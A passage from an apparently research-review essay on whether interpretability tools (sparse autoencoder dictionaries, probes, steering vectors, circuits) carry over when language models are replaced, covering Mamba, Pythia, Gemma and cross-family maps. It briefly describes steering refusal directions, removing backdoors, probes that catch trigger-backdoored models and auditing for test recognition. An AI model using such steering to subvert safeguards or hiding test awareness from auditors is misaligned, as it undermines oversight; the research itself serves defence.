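This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 if two latents are active on exactly the same tokens. The best match for any Mamba latent scored only 0.41, and Nagaraj and colleagues counted everything above 0.35 as aligned. They chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores. If two latents are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that they coincide on only about 52 per cent of the tokens where either one of them is active on its own count:

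2 × 0.35 / (1 + 0.35) ≈ 0.52

In other words, each latent is inactive on nearly half of the tokens that activate the other.

The figure of 99.98 per cent is weak evidence for universality. Nagaraj and colleagues didn't measure how well random pairs would score, and two unrelated latents that were each active on about half of all tokens would reach 0.35 by chance. Latents in a sparse dictionary shouldn't be active nearly that often, but almost all the scores lie in a strangely narrow band between 0.35 and 0.41. Wang and colleagues had found near-perfect matches for almost a third of the latents in a very similar pair of models.

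The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 latents for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The larger Pythia dictionary gave each Mamba latent more possible matches. The main difference the study describes involves a Mamba latent that responded to times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. Mamba's smaller dictionary could equally be the cause, and they acknowledge that only dictionaries of equal size would settle which explanation is right.

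### From Gemma 1 to Gemma 2

Few of these comparisons resemble replacing a model with its successor. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, as well as models of different sizes within a family. They examined whether features that match individually also relate to one another in the same way.

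They first paired latents by their activity, as Wang and colleagues had done, and then compared the latents' directions in two ways. SVCCA finds weighted combinations of dimensions in each model that correlate across the paired latents, so its score is high if a linear map can line up the main directions. RSA measures the distance between every two latents within each model and compares how the two models rank those distances. If the latent for "king" is closer to "queen" than to "river" in one model, the same order in the other model raises the RSA score.

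For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave a similarity score of 0.70 and RSA only 0.195. Randomly paired latents scored below 0.01 on both measures. The main directions of the two models lined up fairly well, but the distances between individual features agreed only weakly. Whether two models have "similar geometry" can therefore depend on which measure a researcher picks.

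The scores also cover only a selected group of latents. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and cases in which several latents had the same partner. This usually left about 20 per cent of the pairs. The filter is reasonable for finding out whether some part of the feature space is shared, but the result is weak evidence about the other 80 per cent.

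Lan and colleagues also tested groups of latents related to particular subjects. The table gives the SVCCA scores for one pair of middle layers in each comparison.

| Subject | Pythia 70M and 160M | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| People and roles | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.60 |

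Random pairings within the same groups scored between 0.05 and 0.17. All the results except the one for countries in Gemma were high enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Some groups were small (21 latents for countries in Gemma and 24 for emotions in Pythia), so the differences between subjects may not mean much. Even so, the Gemma column is direct evidence that some features of a model keep similar relations to one another in its successor.

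Features matched more closely between Gemma 1 2B and its chat version, which is the same model after further training. The SVCCA score at one layer was 0.84, and about half of the feature pairs passed the filter. This fits the earlier finding that dictionaries made for base models can still work on chat versions.

As a control, Lan and colleagues also trained SAEs on a Pythia model whose weights were set at random, apart from those that turn tokens into vectors. They compared these SAEs with SAEs for the trained model and found hardly any similarity. However, the control SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, and even for ordinary models, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs passed the filter when the SAEs were trained so briefly. The quality of the SAEs can affect the apparent similarity of two models more than the choice of models does.

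### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) makes the broadest claim about geometry. It proposes that as models grow, their representations become more alike, even across different architectures and kinds of data, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality. If this were right, turnover would become less of a problem over time, since each new generation would resemble the last more closely.

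Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested how far the similarity extends. They gave 800 multiple-step maths, science, common-sense and truthfulness problems to 16 language models from eight families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Their main measure was centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X is one model's activation vector for a problem, after subtracting the average, and the same row of Y is the other model's. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two models arrange the problems identically apart from a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if the arrangements have no linear relation.

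Usama and Chang split each model's layers at what they call the decision, the first point where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before the decision and 0.274 after it. These averages cover all 91 pairs of 14 models, since they used the two largest models only in a separate check. CKA fell by more than 0.4 in 89 of the pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that models take in a problem in similar ways but work out their answers differently.

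Similarity was also higher on problems that most of the models got wrong (CKA 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Maths was an exception, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do a calculation correctly. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, models should agree most where they represent reality well, so this result counts against a simple version of it.

The most serious of several weaknesses in this evidence concerns CKA itself. Untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. The score of 0.875 before the decision is barely above that of the untrained models. The averages may not cover the same layers, so this comparison is rough, but models clearly don't need to have learned anything in common to have a high CKA. Usama and Chang take the untrained models' high score as a sign that training drives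 models apart from a similar starting point. It could equally mean that CKA is a poor measure of what training adds.

The low score after the decision, 0.274, is also uncertain. Another measurement in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the low score. Usama and Chang also define the decision as the point where a probe can begin to predict whether the answer will be correct, but the model may settle on an answer at a different point.

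Usama and Chang also trained probes on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied them to another model. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes relied on changed 1.5 per cent of answers in a first test, which was limited to five problems, and 5.5 per cent in a larger one. The models may share a little information about whether they will be right, but it apparently has little effect on their answers.

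From this, Usama and Chang infer that findings about how models process their input should carry over to other models, while findings about reasoning in late layers probably won't. They didn't test this by transferring a finding or circuit. The inference is plausible, but it rests on CKA, a geometric score that untrained models also achieve, and two models could use the same circuit even if their late layers had a low CKA.

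### One circuit in two architectures

The best direct evidence on circuits in these studies concerns one fairly simple circuit. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, a language model tends to predict "Potter" next. Researchers call this induction, and in a transformer, two attention heads mostly produce it. The earlier head adds to the position of "Potter" the information that the preceding token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the later head finds a position with that information and copies "Potter" from it.

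Mamba can do the same without attention heads. To find out how, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a version of activation patching in which a swapped activation can affect the answer only along chosen routes. They replaced activations with ones from a text in which a different token had followed the first "Harry". Swapping the recurrent state at layer 17 reduced the score for "Potter" more than swapping it at any of the other 23 layers.

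They then traced where that information entered the state. Before each state update, Mamba mixes a token with the few tokens just before it. At the token after "Potter", this mixture includes both "Harry" and "Potter", and layer 17 stores the pair in its state. At the second "Harry", the model can then retrieve "Potter". Both architectures therefore link a token to the one before it, store the link and look it up later, but Mamba stores it one position further on.

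Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif. Mamba could in principle have stored the pair at "Potter", and they don't know why it stores it one position later. Preliminary results on a second task, in which the model has to work out who receives an object, showed the same pattern. The difference is small, but it could mislead a researcher who applied the transformer finding too literally. Swapping the input to Mamba's state at "Potter" has little effect, so if they tested only that position, they might conclude that Mamba had no induction circuit.

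Wang and colleagues also judged the two circuits to be analogous without measuring how similar they were. Induction may be unusually likely to recur across models because so much text repeats itself. According to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, superposition has made larger recurring structures much harder to find in language models than in vision models. This difficulty may partly explain why few matching circuits have been found.

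### Which claim has the best support?

The claim about individual features has the best support, at least for simple features in models that learned from similar text. Wang and colleagues' result is the most convincing because they compared it with results from retrained models and retrained SAEs. The claim about geometry is reasonable for selected features in middle layers, where Lan and colleagues had a control that untrained models failed. CKA scores for whole layers add little support for that claim. For circuits, one good example shows that an algorithm can recur in a different architecture, but it isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

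Complex features may also recur across models. Researchers found the features for known and unknown names in Gemma, Llama and Claude, and tested them by intervening on them, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation. However, three models are too few to show how typical such features are.

If a correlation of 0.95 is enough to copy a label, researchers could copy labels from at least 30 per cent of Pythia's 294,912 latents, or about 88,000, to latents in Mamba. They would still have to train the Mamba dictionaries, but could skip part of the labelling. But the labels that are safest to copy are also the easiest to make again, since an automatic system can readily recognize a latent for percentage signs. An auditor looking for a feature such as the recognition of tests needs help with complex features, which are less likely to have a high correlation, and the auditor can learn little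 from a low one.

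## Can a tool built on one model be carried to another?

A researcher can try to move a working tool from an old model to a new one instead of searching the new model for matching features one at a time. This is easiest if the new model is an altered copy of the old one, because the two probably still represent things with much the same directions. If developers trained the models separately, researchers first have to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. They can also plan ahead by training one dictionary on several models at once.

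### The same model after a change

Google DeepMind adapted its base-model dictionaries to the chat versions of Gemma 3 by continuing to train them on the chat models' own replies to users' prompts. Starting from the existing dictionaries saved time and made it easier to reach the intended sparsity. It also lets researchers compare each chat latent directly with the base latent it started as, without searching for matches.

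Google DeepMind had reason to expect this from earlier experiments on Mistral 7B. Researchers replaced the chat model's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived. A score of 0 per cent is as bad as setting the activations to zero, and 100 per cent means no harm. A dictionary trained on the base model scored 98.85 per cent, and one trained on the chat model scored 99.01 per cent. The two differed more in the share of variance they explained, which was 61 per cent for the base model's dictionary and 69 per cent for the chat model's.

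These scores exclude fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, which had unusually large activations that the base dictionary couldn't rebuild. The researchers largely fixed this by training the dictionary further on 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with 800 million in the original training. But the dictionary for the first Gemma 2B base model did badly on the chat version, probably because chat training had changed that model's weights more than usual.

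Developers also prune models to make them cheaper to run, which means setting some of the weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. A method called Wanda also takes into account how large the input to each weight usually is:

score(i, j) = |W(i, j)| × ‖X(j)‖

Here W(i, j) is the weight from input j to output i, and ‖X(j)‖ is the size of input j over a sample of text. Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores.

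Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights from the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. They found that dictionaries trained on the unpruned models, with no further training, did almost as well on the pruned models as newly trained ones. On one measure of how well a dictionary for an attention layer preserved Gemma's predictions, the original scored 0.852 and the new one 0.824. They also pruned the original dictionary itself, which slightly lowered its score, so the main benefit of this step is a smaller dictionary.

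Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied the Gemma Scope dictionaries to pruned Gemma models. The table gives the share of activation variance that each dictionary did not explain.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 30% removed | Wanda, 50% removed | Magnitude, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.011 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.267 | 0.283 | 0.373 | 0.533 |

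Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune a model with Wanda can keep its dictionaries, at least at moderate levels of pruning. On Gemma 3, the dictionary still reconstructed the activations very well, but the pruned model could no longer predict text and was unusable. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 64 to 822 when Wanda removed 30 per cent of the weights, and to 34,020 at 50 per cent. A low reconstruction error therefore isn't enough to show that the latents still mean what they did.

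Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models to see how many of the original latents would reappear. At 30 per cent Wanda pruning, 67 per cent of Gemma 3's latents had a counterpart. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds shared fewer than 4 per cent of their latents, so Borobia and colleagues treat the 67 per cent as evidence that latents survive pruning. However, they appear to have used the same seed for the original and pruned models' dictionaries, so some latents may match simply because they started as the same random direction. This could also explain the paper's surprising result that rare latents survived best, since a latent that is seldom active gets few updates and stays close to where it started.

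If an altered copy of a model still works well, reusing the old dictionary can save most or all of the training a new one would need. The labels are probably reusable too, although someone should check a sample of them on the altered copy.

### A larger model from the same family

Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, and their activation vectors may differ in length. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps between pairs of models from the same family: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. If x is an activation vector in the smaller model and y is the vector at the same token in the larger one, the two maps are

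y ≈ Qx + q

x ≈ Py + p

where P and Q are matrices and p and q are vectors. They fitted both maps together on ordinary web text, with a penalty if a vector didn't return to its starting point after going there and back.

Researchers tested maps between two models' activations by running the early layers of one model, converting the activations and passing them to the later layers of the other. When the activations went from Gemma 2 9B to 2B, the prediction loss was 8 per cent higher than for the 2B model alone. When they went from 2B to 9B, it was 39 per cent higher than for the 9B model alone. The smaller model's activations apparently lack some of the information the larger one uses.

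The same maps can carry a whole dictionary. An SAE for the smaller model computes f = σ(Ex + b) and rebuilds x as Df + c. Chen and colleagues convert the larger model's vector y into the smaller model's coordinates, apply the SAE and convert the result back:

f = σ(E(Py + p) + b) = σ((EP)y + Ep + b)

ŷ = Q(Df + c) + q = (QD)f + Qc + q

This is an ordinary SAE for the larger model, with encoder EP and decoder QD. It has the same latents as before, and the larger model is needed only to fit the maps.

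The carried dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than those trained on the larger model. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, the unexplained variance rose from 0.21 to 0.42. This is partly because the smaller model's vectors have fewer dimensions. Whatever the dictionary detects has to pass through that smaller space, so it can't use all of the larger model's dimensions.

Chen and colleagues improved carried dictionaries by training them further. In the Pythia pair, training a carried dictionary until it explained about 90 per cent of the variance took 30 to 50 per cent less computation than training one from random weights. This figure includes the computation needed to fit the maps, but not to produce the activations, which took a large amount of computation for Gemma Scope. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps took more computation than it saved. They repeated the training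 experiment on GPT-2 but not on Gemma.

Carrying a single direction requires much less. Averaged over eight datasets, probes trained on Pythia 70M and carried to Pythia 160M were about as accurate as probes trained directly on 160M. Chen and colleagues carried steering vectors that make a model answer in another European language between the Gemma models. The carried vectors worked about as well as the target model's own for some languages and hardly at all for others, and they tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

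In GPT-2, most structural latents, such as one for the last comma in a list, kept a similar role after the move. Semantic latents, such as one for food, more often either kept their role almost completely or lost it. This fits the evidence that simple features match best across models, and suggests that researchers should check each semantic latent before trusting its old label.

Even a latent that keeps its effect when transferred to another model may gain a new one. In GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found a latent that increases a particular head's attention to the first token, which leaves the head less active elsewhere in the text. When they transferred the latent to GPT-2 medium, it did the same for one head, but they also saw it have the opposite effect in that model.

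The models in each of these pairs have the same training data and the same way of splitting text into tokens. A model's successor may differ from it in both.

### Across families

Oozeer and colleagues (2025) moved steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors between models of up to three billion parameters, using maps trained on data from each task. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) cite that work and test a wider range of models. They used 11 chat models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral), with between one and 72 billion parameters. Using each model as the source for each of the other ten gives 110 source-target pairs.

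For each pair, they ran the same prompts through both models and recorded the residual stream at the last token, scaled to unit length. They then chose the map W to minimize

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of X is the source's vector for one prompt, and the same row of Y is the target's, both after subtracting the averages. This is ridge regression. The second term, whose weight is λ, discourages the map from relying on patterns that the prompts barely support. The prompts have no labels. The basic set contained 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains.

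The main tool was a refusal direction. The researchers averaged the source's activations over 128 harmful requests, did the same for 128 harmless ones and took the difference. When they add this direction to a model's activations, the model refuses even harmless requests. They carried the direction through the map, added it to the target and counted refusals of 64 new harmless requests. They report the result as recovery:

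R = (E(carried) − E(0)) / (E(native) − E(0))

Here E(carried) is the refusal rate with the carried direction, E(native) is the rate with the target model's own direction, and E(0) is the rate with neither. In an invented example, if the target refuses 2 per cent of harmless requests with neither direction, 72 per cent with its own and 37 per cent with the carried one, recovery is (37 − 2)/(72 − 2), or 50 per cent.

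A model might also start refusing because any disturbance confuses it, so Armstrong and colleagues added random directions of the same strength. They also passed random directions from the source model through the map to check whether the map itself pushes everything toward refusal. None of these controls recovered more than 1 per cent of the effect.

The other two tools only read activations. The correctness direction points from wrong answers toward right ones, averaged over 50 labelled questions. To answer a multiple-choice question, the researchers pick the option whose activations lie furthest along this direction. This often worked better than asking the model. Gemma 2 9B's score on ARC, a set of science questions, rose from 64 to 85 per cent with the model's own direction. The researchers also used TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For both sets, recovery is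 the share of this gain that the carried direction reproduces, so a negative value means the carried direction did worse than asking the model. The last tool was a probe that tells positive film reviews from negative ones. For this probe, the researchers report accuracy instead of recovery, and the target models' own probes averaged 89.5 per cent.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
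|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| School maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Control: random direction, no map | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The task prompts are unlabelled text of the kind the tool works on. For refusal, they were 256 harmful and 256 harmless requests, but 16 of each were enough to recover an average of 102 per cent of the effect. Of the 500 runs with these smaller samples, 97 per cent recovered at least 80 per cent of the effect, but the worst recovered only 44 per cent.

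Armstrong and colleagues measured the 102 per cent recovery at one steering strength for each target. Over the full range of strengths, recovery was 95 per cent, so the higher figure doesn't mean that carrying a direction to another model improves it.

In one example, researchers added the refusal direction from Qwen 2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 70B and asked it to list three jobs related to programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual when the map between the models was built from ordinary questions, but refused when task prompts were included, as it did with its own direction.

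Once the map included task prompts, the choice of models made little difference to recovery on refusal, which averaged 102 per cent both within and between families. A direction from the smallest Llama model recovered 101 per cent in the 70B model, and one transferred the other way recovered 96 per cent. Results on ARC were less consistent, with a 95 per cent interval of 66 to 101 per cent. Directions from the two smallest source models recovered between −25 and 89 per cent, while those from all the larger models recovered at least 86 per cent.

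### How much of the tool does the map cover?

The ARC result helps explain why the prompts matter so much. The basic set already included 600 ARC questions, but without answers. The correctness direction is used on questions followed by a possible answer, and the map had not been trained on activations from text of that kind.

Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a score. Suppose the target's activations really are a linear function of the source's, so that Y = XA apart from noise. The ideal carried version of a source direction δ would be δA. Ridge regression gives a slightly different map:

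W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY = SA, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

The carried direction is therefore δSA, and everything depends on what S does to δ. If the prompts' activations vary along a certain direction by a total of s, S multiplies that direction by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1:

s = 99: the map keeps 0.99

s = 1: the map keeps 0.5

s = 0: the map keeps nothing

School maths problems hardly differ in how harmful they are, so a map that has seen nothing else loses most of the refusal direction. The coverage score is the share of the direction's length that S preserves:

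c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖

It ranges from 0 to 1, and researchers can compute it without any labels from the target. Armstrong and colleagues prove that it limits the angle θ between the expected carried direction and the target's own:

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

κ is at least 1, and it is larger if A shrinks δ compared with the direction that A stretches most. In the best case, κ = 1. The average coverage of the refusal direction was 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 with task prompts, which gives

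c = 0.995: sin θ ≤ 0.10, so θ is at most about 6 degrees

c = 0.88: sin θ ≤ 0.47, so θ is at most about 28 degrees

If κ were 2, the second limit would rise to about 72 degrees, and for κ above about 2.1 the formula would allow any error. Real pairs are probably not close to the best case. A direction off by 28 degrees still has 88 per cent of its length along the correct direction, yet recovery with ordinary questions was only 54 per cent.

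The score did predict recovery, which averaged 99 per cent when the coverage of the refusal direction was at least 0.95 and 4 per cent when it was below 0.8. The rank correlation between c and recovery was 0.67 across all the refusal runs, similar for the correctness directions, and 0.45 for the sentiment probe. These runs include maps from deliberately unsuitable prompts, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among maps built only from ordinary questions, c did not predict which pairs of models would do well at refusal (correlation −0.05). A researcher can use c to check whether the prompts are suitable, but not to choose a source model.

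To choose a source model, Armstrong and colleagues put mapped activations from each candidate into the target model and measured how much the target's predictions changed. Picking the source that changed them least raised refusal recovery with ordinary questions from 54 to 67 per cent. The best choice, which they could identify only afterwards, would have raised it to 80 per cent.

### Why have others found less?

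An earlier paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), reported that maps fitted on one domain failed on others. The new experiments reproduced this. The measure is

R² = 1 − (squared error of the map) / (squared error of guessing the average)

At mid depth, maps fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight, where their squared error was almost three times that of guessing the average. A single map fitted on all nine domains had an R² of 0.47, about as good as the specialized maps on their own domains. But when Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map on eight domains and tested it on the ninth, R² was −0.62. So a varied set of prompts isn't enough if it leaves out the kind of text the tool has to work on.

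Poor coverage explains the results of Syed (2026) less fully. Syed used the same kind of map to carry a direction for misaligned behaviour between four model families. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the direction changed the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much. Poor coverage could explain a weak effect from the carried direction, but not strong effects from random ones, which suggest that the measure of misalignment responds to almost any disturbance. Random directions almost never made a model refuse to name three jobs, which is a more distinctive behaviour.

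Agarwal (2026) carried concept directions over all 20 ordered pairs of five models. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) gives the share of cases in which each kind of direction had an effect: 71.0 per cent for the carried directions, 68.0 for the models' own and 65.7 for a baseline. The advantage of the carried directions was not statistically significant. If these rates are put into the recovery formula, they give

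(71.0 − 65.7) / (68.0 − 65.7) = 5.3 / 2.3 ≈ 230 per cent

This figure is meaningless because the models' own directions barely beat the baseline, which left almost nothing to recover. Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out targets whose own tool didn't work well enough. That makes their ratios more reliable, but the 102 per cent applies only to models where the tool already worked. Agarwal also found that carried steering worked less well in models below about 1.7 billion weights. Armstrong and colleagues didn't find this for refusal, where their two smallest targets recovered 97 and 102 per cent.

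*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* is therefore good evidence that a simple direction can be carried between families, though it is a new preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed. All 11 models are transformers from 2024, so the experiments don't cover a change of architecture or a gap of several years. The paper tests only linear tools, not SAEs or circuits. Armstrong and colleagues also didn't try to steer with the correctness and sentiment directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the best direction for reading a property and the best one for steering can differ, so a probe that still reads a property well in the new model might steer badly.

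### Is carrying cheaper than rebuilding?

Armstrong and colleagues also compared each carried tool with one built directly in the target from the same prompts, with and without labels. The table gives the recovery for each.

| Tool | Prompts | Carried | Built in the target, no labels | Built in the target, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 16 of each kind | 103% | 92% | 97% |
| ARC | 10 questions | 44% | −76% | 70% |
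| ARC | 200 questions | 88% | −14% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA | 10 questions | 91% | 81% | 96% |
| TruthfulQA | 200 questions | 98% | 86% | 101% |

Rebuilding a refusal direction on a new model takes no more work than carrying one over from another model. Both require the same 32 prompts, and the only labelling needed is sorting them into harmful and harmless. The experiment is still useful because it tests Usama and Chang's finding that information shared between models had little causal effect on their answers. The carried refusal direction, by contrast, clearly changes what the target model does.

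Carrying a tool over helps more when there are no labels for the target model, as the ARC rows show. Armstrong and colleagues estimate that the carried ARC direction is about as useful as 25 labelled questions. The sentiment probe, carried with ten unlabelled reviews, was 9 points more accurate than a probe built in the target from ten labelled ones, but with 25 reviews the labelled probe was slightly ahead.

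In practice, this comparison makes carrying a tool look better than it is. A label such as "correct answer" or "positive review" describes the text, so it stays the same when the model changes. A researcher who still has the labelled texts used to build the tool on the source model can run them through the target model and build a new tool without further labelling.

Carrying a tool to a new model would save more work if the labels used to train it depended on the model. For example, to train a probe that predicts whether a model is about to make a mistake, researchers have to collect and grade that model's answers, then repeat this for the next model. Carrying would also help if another group had published a direction but kept its data private. In both cases, the researcher needs activations from both models, so the old model must still be available.

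For now, the tools that transfer best are the ones that take the least work to rebuild. A dictionary takes far more work, so transferring it could save more, but the best result between separately trained models is Chen and colleagues' 30 to 50 per cent reduction within a family. Even fitting the map is harder between families. Armstrong and colleagues could compare one vector per prompt, at the last token, but a dictionary describes every token, and two models that split a sentence differently have no exact match for many of their tokens.

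### One dictionary for several models

Instead of transferring a dictionary from one model to another, researchers can train it on several models from the start. Google DeepMind describes a crosscoder as an SAE that takes concatenated activations from several sources. The sources can be different layers of one model, as in Gemma Scope 2, or different models. With two models, each latent has a direction in both, so one label can describe the latent in both models.

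Universal SAEs give each model its own encoder and decoder but use one shared set of latents. Each training step encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model and uses the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of every model. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini point out in *SPARC* (2025) that nothing in this procedure directly makes the models use the same latents for the same input, so a latent might be active often in one model and never in another.

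SPARC adds such a rule. For each input, every encoder gives each latent a score. The method sums the scores over all the models and keeps the k latents with the highest totals:

active latents = top k of Σ h(s)

where h(s) is the list of scores from model s. Every model has to use these latents, although their strengths can differ. Training minimizes

Σ ‖x(s) − D(s)z(s)‖² + λ Σ ‖x(t) − D(t)z(s)‖²

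apart from a rescaling of the errors. Here x(s) is model s's activation vector, z(s) holds its latent strengths and D(s) is its decoder. The first sum measures how well each model's latents rebuild its own activations. The second covers every pair of different models and measures how well the latents from one rebuild the activations of the other.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on photographs and captions, using the image model DINO and the image and text halves of CLIP, which links pictures to words. They measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently each latent represented the same concept in all three. SPARC scored 0.80 and a universal SAE scored 0.22. Of SPARC's 8,192 latents, 84 per cent were active in all three models and the rest in none. In the universal SAE, 45 per cent were active in all three and about half in only one or two.

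Part of SPARC's advantage follows from its design. If the method makes every model use the same latents for a photograph of a bus, those latents will naturally appear to represent buses in every model. The second sum in the training loss is a better safeguard against false matches, because a latent that meant different things in two models would be of little use for reconstructing one model's activations from the other's. SPARC also hasn't shown that the approach works for two generations of language model, where the inputs are long texts and the tokens may not line up.

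With turnover, the important question is whether a new model can join later without retraining the whole dictionary. In SPARC, all the encoders and decoders learn together. In principle, researchers could leave the old ones unchanged, run the same inputs through an old model and the new one, and record the old model's latents z. They could then fit a decoder for the new model by minimizing

‖x(new) − D(new)z‖²

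which is ordinary linear regression, and train an encoder to predict z from the new model's activations. *One Adapter Pair per Model*, which converts every model's activations into a common form before applying the dictionary, suggests a similar shortcut. A newcomer would need one conversion into the common form and one back. For 11 models, that makes 22 conversions, compared with 110 maps if every model needs a direct one to every other.

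A dictionary extended in this way could describe only the features it already had. For example, if the earlier models had never learned to recognize tests, the dictionary would probably have no latent for this, no matter how well the new model fit the dictionary. An auditor looking for that feature would have to train new latents on the new model.

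## Do methods fall out of use because models change?

Moving a tool to a new model is worth the effort only if people still want to use the method on that model. A method can fall out of use because researchers move to models on which it doesn't work, or on which nobody has a question it could answer. Researchers can also drop a method because they find that it never worked as well as they had thought, or that something simpler does the same job.

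These two kinds of obsolescence call for different decisions. If turnover is the main danger, it makes sense to work on making methods easier to port and on methods that assume little about the architecture. If the method is weak, easier porting only spreads it to more models, and researchers would do better to spend the first few days comparing it with a simple alternative.

Checking how well a method works on its original models can help tell the causes apart. If it still works there but researchers have moved to newer models, turnover explains why it fell out of use. If it works poorly there too, researchers would probably have abandoned it even if no new models had appeared.

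### Pictures of neurons

Feature visualization dates from 2015. Researchers start with an image of random noise and keep adjusting its pixels to make a chosen neuron in an image classifier more active. The finished picture suggests what the neuron detects.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, explains why many people lost confidence in these pictures. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and pictures not selected for clarity tend to be abstract and strange. The essay describes a worse problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The maps barely changed when researchers set some of the classifier's layers to random values, so they can't have depended much on what those layers had learned.

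All of these problems appeared on the image classifiers themselves. Turnover probably contributed too, because interest moved to language models, whose inputs are words, and a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. But the trouble with single neurons probably mattered more, since it also appeared in language models and led researchers to develop SAEs.

### Maps of attention

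Google released BERT, a transformer for analysing text, in 2018. Its attention weights were easy to plot, and researchers soon found attention heads that linked verbs to their objects. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported that they could often replace a network's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction. They tested older recurrent networks with attention, not BERT, and other researchers disputed how much followed from the result. But this objection to treating attention weights as explanations came within a year of BERT's release, so model turnover can't explain it.

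People who studied BERT's neurons had a similar disappointment. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 paper in which researchers collected the sentences that most activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern. When they repeated the search on the same, unchanged model with another dataset, the neuron responded most to quite different sentences.

Researchers still use attention maps but trust them less. They can test what a map suggests by patching or blocking the connection. Model turnover threatens the use of attention maps more now than it did in 2019, because some newer architectures have no attention weights to plot.

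### Probes

Linear probes have lasted much better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 paper for the technique. Researchers have since used probes to study how language models represent information, to remove knowledge from them, and to catch models deliberately trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. In 2026, Armstrong and colleagues trained probes on 11 models that didn't exist when the technique was new.

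The individual probes from 2016 are of little use now, but probing has lasted because it needs only activations and labelled examples, and researchers can usually reuse the labels. Probes can detect only what someone has thought to label, and they may pick up an accidental difference between two sets of examples. Still, other methods, including SAEs, have had trouble outperforming them.

### SAEs against simple probes

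SAEs became popular for language models in 2023. By early 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked on them extensively and wanted to know whether they could do anything useful that simpler tools could not. The team chose the practical task of recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts because they thought harmful intent might be a combination of a few simple concepts, such as danger and violence. A probe limited to a few SAE latents would then have to rely on those concepts, while an ordinary probe, which can use every activation value, might rely on accidental patterns in the training prompts.

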